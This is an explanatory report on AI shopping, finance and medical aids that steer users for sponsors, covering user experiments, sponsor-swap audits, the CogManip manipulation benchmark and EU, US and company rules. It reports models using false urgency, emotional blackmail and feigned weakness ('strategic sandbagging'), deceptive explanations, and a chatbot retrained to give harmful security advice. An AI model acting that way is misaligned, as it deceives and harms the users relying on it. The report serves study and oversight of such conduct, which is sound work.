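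Yazan and colleagues also gave half the participants a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot, though the plausible range runs from almost no increase to nearly four times as high. Together with Liao and Sundar's result, this suggests that a friendly tone can weaken people's resistance to bad information. A manipulator could easily add such a tone, and no fact-checking tool would flag it.

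### When explanations help and when they mislead

Users can spot an error in an explanation if they can check the explanation against something the aid doesn't control. In the maze experiments, people could see that the path the AI highlighted ran through a wall. Often, users have nothing like this to check against. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, explanations based on examples or on features of the case had no effect on whether people relied on AI appropriately. Showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect in those studies either.

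An explanation written to deceive can do harm. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,192 people made 20 judgements each. An AI labelled information as true or false, sometimes deceptively, with or without an explanation. Deceptive labels persuaded people more when they came with an explanation. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones, perhaps because a writer who can invent reasons can choose the most convincing ones.

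This was a direct test of explanations against deception, and the result counts against the idea that they protect the user. A rule requiring a shopping chatbot to give reasons for each recommendation could make a dishonest chatbot more effective.

In a small laboratory study, false reasons led people to take harmful actions. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), Lit, Crowder and colleagues asked 15 people to set up the security of a work laptop with a chatbot's help. The chatbot gave sound advice on the first three tasks. The researchers then secretly switched to a version they had trained to give harmful advice, such as using a password of three or four characters. Eight people followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it.

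People distrusted advice to skip encryption or disable the screen lock because it conflicted with what they knew. They were more willing to install several antivirus programs at once. The chatbot's stated reason, that one program might catch what another missed, sounds sensible, but doing so is bad practice.

The study probably overstates how easily people give in, because participants were told to act on the chatbot's advice and could not look anything up online.

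### A human second opinion

A person can make an AI's advice more persuasive, even though asking a person for advice seems an obvious protection. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, ran a field experiment with one of Germany's largest savings banks. They trained a model to advise on investing in personal loans, then showed its advice to bankers, who had the final say over what to recommend. The bankers changed the kind of advice customers received without lowering its average quality.

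Customers who visited a bank branch received money to invest and made a first decision. Each then saw advice described as coming from an AI, from a banker working with an AI, or from a banker alone. The last two groups received the same kind of advice, since the bankers had used the AI in both cases. Customers followed the banker-and-AI advice more than the AI's, especially for riskier loans. They followed it about as much as advice described as the banker's alone, so they don't seem to have preferred it because it combined human and machine.

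A further online experiment found no sign that people expected human involvement to improve the advice, but they had more emotional trust in advice that involved a person. In the bank, this left customers better off because the advice was good. Yang and colleagues say the effect could work "for better or worse", though they did not test mistaken or manipulative advice.

The same trust could also lead people to accept a bad recommendation. A bank whose software favoured the bank's own products could have an adviser approve each recommendation, and customers might then be more likely to follow it, particularly when they felt unsure. Practice Fusion's alert likewise affected patients through doctors they had reason to trust.

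A second opinion is more likely to help if it comes from someone who is not involved in the sale and earns nothing from it. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the measures that improved reliance. The person giving the second opinion should also form a view before seeing the AI's recommendation, as users do in some cognitive forcing designs. Someone who only approves what is already on the screen may reassure the person being advised without checking the advice.

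### Auditing the aid by changing its sponsor

All of these measures rely on the user, or someone close to the user, to spot bad advice one decision at a time. An audit can instead look for a pattern across many decisions. In the simplest version, a script sends an aid the same shopping questions with brand A as the sponsor and again with brand B as the sponsor. The products, prices, reviews and user details stay the same. If the aid recommends A more often when A pays, the payment must be influencing the advice.

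The method works even for novels because the auditor doesn't have to decide which product is best. Salvi and colleagues used the same logic when they assigned sponsorship to books at random, but they measured what readers chose. An audit of the aid's recommendations needs no human participants, so it can be much larger.

How many conversations it needs depends on the size of the bias. Let a be the share of conversations that recommend brand A when B pays, and b the share when A pays. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of conversations needed in each condition is roughly

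**n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²**

The 7.85 comes from the two error rates, since (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 7.85. For shares of 20% and 25%, the top of the fraction is 0.16 + 0.1875 = 0.3475 and the bottom is 0.05² = 0.0025. Dividing gives 139, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 1,090.

| Recommended when B pays | Recommended when A pays | Bias | Conversations per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
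| 20% | 58% | 38 points | about 22 |
| 20% | 30% | 10 points | about 290 |
| 20% | 25% | 5 points | about 1,090 |
| 20% | 22% | 2 points | about 6,500 |

The auditor could easily detect a bias of 38 points, roughly the difference between the persuasive chatbot and the search page in the book experiment. The formula is approximate for such small samples, but a few hundred conversations would be ample. With 150 in each condition, the auditor could estimate the bias to within about 10 points. Detecting a bias half as large takes roughly four times as many conversations, so a company that steers users only slightly is much harder to catch.

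The audit has to vary its questions, because asking about headphones a thousand times reveals little about how the aid recommends suitcases. It should also include users who are easy to exploit, such as someone who says they know nothing about insurance, in case the aid steers only them. If the auditor tests 100 product categories separately at a 5% significance level, about five will look biased by chance, so any suspicious result needs a second test.

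Changing the sponsor can also miss some kinds of steering. If brands A and B both pay and the aid hides every brand that doesn't, switching between them may not expose the hiding, but a third condition with no sponsor would. An aid might also attach warnings to a favoured brand's rivals without naming a favourite, as the book chatbots did, so the auditor should count warnings as well as recommendations.

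The main obstacle is that outsiders usually lack the access to change who is paying. They can therefore only compare answers from before and after a sponsorship deal begins, and prices and the model may also have changed in that time.

### Benchmarks for manipulation

Benchmarks let buyers and developers compare models on the same tasks. The benchmark *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios, including 200 about consumer advice. In each scenario, the model talked for four turns with GPT-4o, which played a user with particular weaknesses. Another copy of GPT-4o then read the conversation and the model's private reasoning, and scored the model from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics, including false urgency, invented facts and emotional blackmail.

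Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had average total scores above 30 out of 150, clearly higher than the other nine models. These four are among the more capable models tested, but GPT-5.4 is also highly capable and scored lower, so more capable models don't necessarily manipulate more. Consumer advice was one of the three areas with the highest scores.

Yue and colleagues also varied the models' instructions. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to push for a particular outcome raised its score for fostering dependence by 0.70 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 0.36. Telling it to respect the user's autonomy lowered the two scores by 1.41 and 1.03. The same instructions hardly changed how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4. A low score under neutral instructions may therefore be a poor predictor of what some models will do for a paying sponsor.

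The test targets manipulation, but it used a simulated user, so no person was at risk of being manipulated. Higher total scores went with much lower resistance in that user (a correlation of −0.89). But GPT-4o both played the user and judged the conversation, so the correlation may partly reflect how that one model represents manipulation. With real people, Akbulut and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's propensity to manipulate and how effective the manipulation was.

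The total score is also hard to interpret because it combines emotional blackmail with "strategic sandbagging", in which the model feigns weakness to lower the user's guard. Sandbagging was one of the most common tactics, but the simulated user resisted more where it was frequent, so a higher total may not mean more harm. Fourteen human annotators scored 1,680 of the conversations, which provides some check on the AI judge, but they too rated transcripts.

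A company can use a benchmark like this to avoid models that readily use emotional pressure. The benchmark can't show whether the finished shopping aid favours whoever pays, because that depends on the instructions and product data the company adds later. A change-of-sponsor audit can check for this because it tests the finished product.

### Matching the measure to the decision

None of these experiments compared several safeguards against the same manipulative aid. The matches below are therefore inferences from how each safeguard works and what drawbacks it has.

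For cheap, frequent choices, audits look more promising than interrupting the buyer. Suppose one purchase in ten carries a $2 overcharge, and a 30-second pause prevents 16% of these, about the same as the reduction in over-reliance from forcing in the ingredient experiment. Each pause then saves 0.10 × 0.16 × $2, or about 3 cents, which is less than $4 per hour of the buyer's time. An audit costs the same whether the aid has a thousand users or a million, and it also covers orders too small to need approval.

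When a choice is hard to check, more time helps only if the person has some way to use it. Someone comparing two funds would benefit less from extra time than from an independent calculator that shows the total cost in pounds for the amount they plan to invest. The calculator should appear automatically, since about a third of the participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment never opened an ordinary web page to check. The seller should not supply it, because the evidence that such tools help comes from tests of honest ones.

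Serious, rare decisions can justify the time of an independent reviewer. If 2% of recommendations for a treatment are wrong, each mistake costs $50,000, and a second doctor catches half of the mistakes, a second opinion is worth 0.02 × 0.50 × $50,000, or $500. The second doctor should examine the patient's record before seeing the AI's recommendation and should have no financial tie to the treatment.

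These decisions also call for audits large enough to detect a small bias, because even a small bias can do serious harm. A patient can ask for a second opinion, but only the aid's maker, a large buyer such as a hospital group, or a regulator is likely to have the access an audit requires.

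## Laws and company rules that set duties by the size of the harm

Regulators can demand the access needed for an audit, but they can't examine every shopping chatbot as closely as a tool that helps doctors choose cancer drugs. Many rules therefore impose the strictest duties where people could lose the most, while a few base duties on whether the user can check the advice. The book chatbot, the fund chatbot and Practice Fusion's opioid alert are useful for testing these rules because the possible harm ranges from buying a dull novel to becoming addicted to opioids.

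### The EU's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and bans some uses of AI outright. Its ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), applies only if four conditions all hold:

1. Someone sells, deploys or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or have that effect, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
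4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Offenders face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not define manipulative techniques or significant harm. The main source on both is the non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* from February 2025.

Under the guidelines, a technique can be manipulative even if people notice it, provided they can't resist it. That is closer to Noggle's account than to Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation as hidden influence. The ban doesn't require intent, so a chatbot that learns manipulative behaviour in training can fall under it, unless the behaviour is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions.

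The chatbot that concealed its bias towards sponsored books probably meets the first three conditions, since it hid its aim and changed what many readers chose. It almost certainly fails the fourth, since the worst outcome was a book the reader did not enjoy. The labelled version might also fail the condition on technique, because an appeal to reason and emotion can count as lawful persuasion if it makes the system's objectives clear (DLA Piper, 2025).

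Investors in the fund experiment lost pennies, which is far too little to count as significant harm. A real saver who loses £8,400 over 30 years has a better case, because the guidelines treat long-lasting harm as typically significant. It would be no defence that the chatbot's statements about fees were true, because the European Commission draws on EU consumer law, under which accurate information can still mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. But the Commission's own example of financial harm is a chatbot that offers fraudulent products, and a genuine fund with high fees is not fraudulent. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, partly because the fines are so high.

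Opioid addiction is plainly a significant harm. The ban covers harm to a third person, so it does not matter that the alert influenced the doctor and hurt the patient. The first condition is harder to meet, because the Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and Practice Fusion's alert worked by fixed thresholds. The ban would probably not have covered the alert, although it would cover a language model that did the same job.

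### Small losses to many people

The guidelines are ambiguous about small losses spread over many people. The number of people affected and the cumulative effect of repeated actions both count towards whether a harm is significant. But the European Commission adds that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". On the most natural reading, a large number of victims can make a serious harm worse, but trivial harms don't become serious by adding up. A practice that deprived a million readers of 50 cents' worth of enjoyment each would then fall outside the ban.

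Repeated losses to the same person are more likely to qualify, because short-lived and reversible effects may count if they occur frequently. If a purchasing agent overcharges a household by $2 on 100 orders a year, an authority could consider the $200 total rather than each $2 overcharge.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of AI that targets older people with deceptive offers and scams. The ban might also cover a chatbot that steers someone in financial distress towards a payday loan, but it too requires significant harm.

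Ordinary consumer law fills much of the gap. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies alongside the AI Act and bans misleading practices likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. It sets no minimum loss, so a European bookshop whose chatbot hid who paid for its recommendations could break the law when selling a €7 novel.

### High-risk duties that do not apply yet

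The AI Act also sets duties for "high-risk" AI, including duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. This category covers AI for listed uses, such as hiring and credit assessment, and AI in products that already fall under safety law, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

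| Duty | Original date | Current date | Applies in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Yes |
| High-risk duties for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | No |

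The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that authorities have been able to enforce the Act's bans since August 2025. The duty to disclose that a shopper is dealing with an AI does little against steering, because the shopper still doesn't learn who pays for the advice.

The duties will apply to a high-risk system already on the market when they begin only if its maker later changes the design significantly, so a company can benefit from launching early and changing little. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

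Readers and investors would get little from these duties even after 2027, because the listed uses include credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not recommending books or funds. An AI version of the opioid alert would probably be high-risk, because EU law treats most software that guides treatment as a medical device.

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, addresses over-reliance most directly. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, though, since planted errors misled even doctors who had trained to evaluate AI output. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It also would not have helped much against the pain alert, because the alert's menu contained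 no plainly wrong entry to catch.

### Whether the doctor can check

US law pays more attention to checking. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, and so falls outside the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
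3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion is about complexity, because it depends on whether the user has the information and time to check the recommendation. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), gives two examples that show how this can matter more than the stakes. One tool ranks chemotherapy drugs. It can stay outside the device rules because it gives the doctor the full studies behind the ranking, summarises their strength and identifies the ones that best match the patient. Another tool ranks depression treatments in much the same way but does not provide the full studies or identify the best matches, so it is a device, although a bad choice of cancer drug may be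 at least as dangerous.

Urgency matters for the same reason. The FDA holds that software for time-critical decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation. It doesn't plan to regulate a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but it does plan to regulate one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. Urgent decisions are often high-stakes, but software for a high-stakes decision can go unregulated if the doctor has a week to think. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

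The law also treats patients differently from professionals. Software that advises patients counts as a device even if a doctor could easily check the same advice, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some tools. The government can also withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

The pain alert had several features of exempt software but fell short of the FDA's guidance. It used pain scores and diagnoses, offered doctors a list of options and left them time to think. The FDA includes lists of treatments and recommended pain assessments among its examples of functions that can be exempt. Under that guidance, however, recommendations should not omit material information, and the alert left out official advice against starting patients on extended-release opioids. Doctors also could not properly review the basis for the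 options without knowing that a marketing department had helped write them.

Developers usually decide for themselves, at least at first, whether their software qualifies, which is a weakness. A developer with a secret sponsor would cite the journal article behind the menu and not mention the marketing department's involvement. The guidance also does not address labelling for decision software that a drug maker distributes or has someone else distribute, which is very close to what happened with Practice Fusion. RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on prescription drug apps* describes newer guidance on software for use alongside prescription medicines, but its examples are tools such as symptom trackers and dose reminders, not alerts to doctors.

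In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about regulating generative AI, which proposes two scales. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supports the approach, describes them as how independently a device acts and how consequential an incorrect output would be. Neither scale measures how easily a doctor can check the output or who paid for it. The second scale may also not cover a list of nine treatments that includes an opioid, because such a list isn't exactly an incorrect output. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency aims to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

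### Financial advisers and their chatbots

In US finance, the strongest duties depend on who gives the advice, not on how much the client could lose. Investment advisers have a fiduciary duty to put their clients' interests first. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest, and to consider its costs. These duties apply to recommendations from a firm's software as well as from its staff, and they set no minimum loss. A US broker whose chatbot pushed the worse index fund would probably violate these duties even if the customer lost only $5.

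The rules on conflicts of interest are weaker. Brokers can deal with many of the firm's own conflicts by disclosing them, but disclosing the bank's interest had no measurable effect in the fund experiment. Firms must mitigate incentives that could lead an individual employee to put the firm first. Because this requirement refers to natural persons, it covers a salesperson's commission but apparently not an instruction to a chatbot. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed making firms eliminate or neutralise such conflicts in technology that guides investors, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

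A general-purpose chatbot may escape both sets of duties, because its maker is usually neither a registered adviser nor a broker. It is unsettled whether giving personalised investment tips could make it one. The Financial Conduct Authority's survey of young British investors suggests that users may not notice the difference.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Some AI companies set their own capability thresholds above which a model needs extra protection. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has included a threshold for harmful manipulation since September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. Such a model needs a safety review before release. Google reported in November 2025 that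 Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold.

Akbulut and colleagues describe the experiments behind that assessment. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro and then made decisions, including whether to commit money. The model could change what people believed and did, but the results varied by topic and country. That variation supports testing a model in the setting where people will use it, as a threshold tied to high-stakes contexts requires.

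The experiments did not expose anyone to significant harm, because that would be unethical. Judging whether a model could cause severe harm therefore means extrapolating from small losses to large ones. The comparison group also read information cards that favoured one side, so the experiments measured what the conversation added to slanted reading. The effect compared with neutral information could be larger.

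None of the three cases would come near this threshold. A small, cheap model was enough to steer investors, and Practice Fusion's alert did not need a language model. Limiting what the most capable models can do may help prevent a mass manipulation campaign, but a shop that wants to overcharge its customers can use a far less capable model.

### Scoring agents without hiding a grave risk

Companies that build their own agents also need a way to decide which ones to examine most closely. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) proposes scoring each agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions, such as autonomy, reversibility and the sensitivity of its data. A simple average of such scores can hide a serious risk. An agent with one 3 and eleven 1s averages about 1.17. With the other scores at 1, it would take three 3s to reach 1.5, the scheme's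 line between low and medium risk.

ARC therefore puts an agent in the top tier if any single score is 3. In one example, a decision-support system averages 1.42 but scores 3 for data sensitivity, since such tools may handle medical or financial records. Its average would make it low-risk, but the 3 makes it high-risk, so it needs controls such as outside validation and continuous monitoring.

The average never determines the tier under these rules, because an agent is low-risk only if every score is 1, and any agent that averages 1.5 or more must have at least one score above 1.

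The result still depends on who does the scoring. Liu and colleagues give their example of a purchasing agent a 1 for "action authority", the score for a system that only reads or advises, although the scheme assigns 3 to full authority to carry out transactions. A 3 would move the agent from medium to high risk. They describe their scores as illustrative, but a company that wanted lighter controls could deliberately choose the lower score.

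None of the twelve dimensions covers conflicts of interest, so an agent scores the same whether or not its maker takes commissions from sellers. The opioid alert would reach the top tier because it handles health records, not because it promotes an addictive drug. The book chatbot would probably reach that tier too, because anything public-facing scores 3 for the scale of potential harm. Of the seven example agents, four are high-risk and none is low-risk. Liu and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that early warnings help developers build protections. But if most agents are in the top tier, a company learns little about which to examine first.

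### Whether duties should depend on the stakes

The argument for tiers is that reviewers' time is scarce. In the invented example from the accounting of harm, a shopping aid costs its users $800,000 and a medical aid does $5 million of damage. If a thorough review costs $500,000 and halves the harm, it would prevent $2.5 million of harm from the medical aid but only $400,000 from the shopping aid, which is less than the review costs. Heavy duties on every small shopping tool would also discourage useful ones.

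This argument supports ranking aids by total harm, which is not how the EU's ban works. If the shopping aid handled 100 million purchases instead of one million, its harm would be $80 million, sixteen times that of the medical aid, and the same review would prevent $40 million of it. Yet each misled buyer would still lose only $2, so a rule that requires significant harm to each person would never apply. One remedy is to count users, as the EU's Digital Services Act does when it places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

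Regulators can also misjudge the stakes, as savers do when they dismiss a small annual fee as trivial. A seller who knows the threshold for a rule can keep each loss just below it. Both the EU's high-risk category and the US test for clinical software depend heavily on the developer's intended purpose. General-purpose chatbots answer health questions even though their makers don't sell them as medical tools, and most people who got health advice in the AI Security Institute's trial said they followed it.

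Rules about payment avoid some of these problems, because nobody has to estimate the harm in advance. Prosecutors pursued Practice Fusion under the anti-kickback law, which bans the payment itself, so they did not have to prove that a patient was harmed. A similar ban on payments for recommendations would protect buyers of novels as well as patients, but it would remove a source of income that pays for free chatbots. It would not stop a company from steering people towards its own products, since no outside payment is involved.
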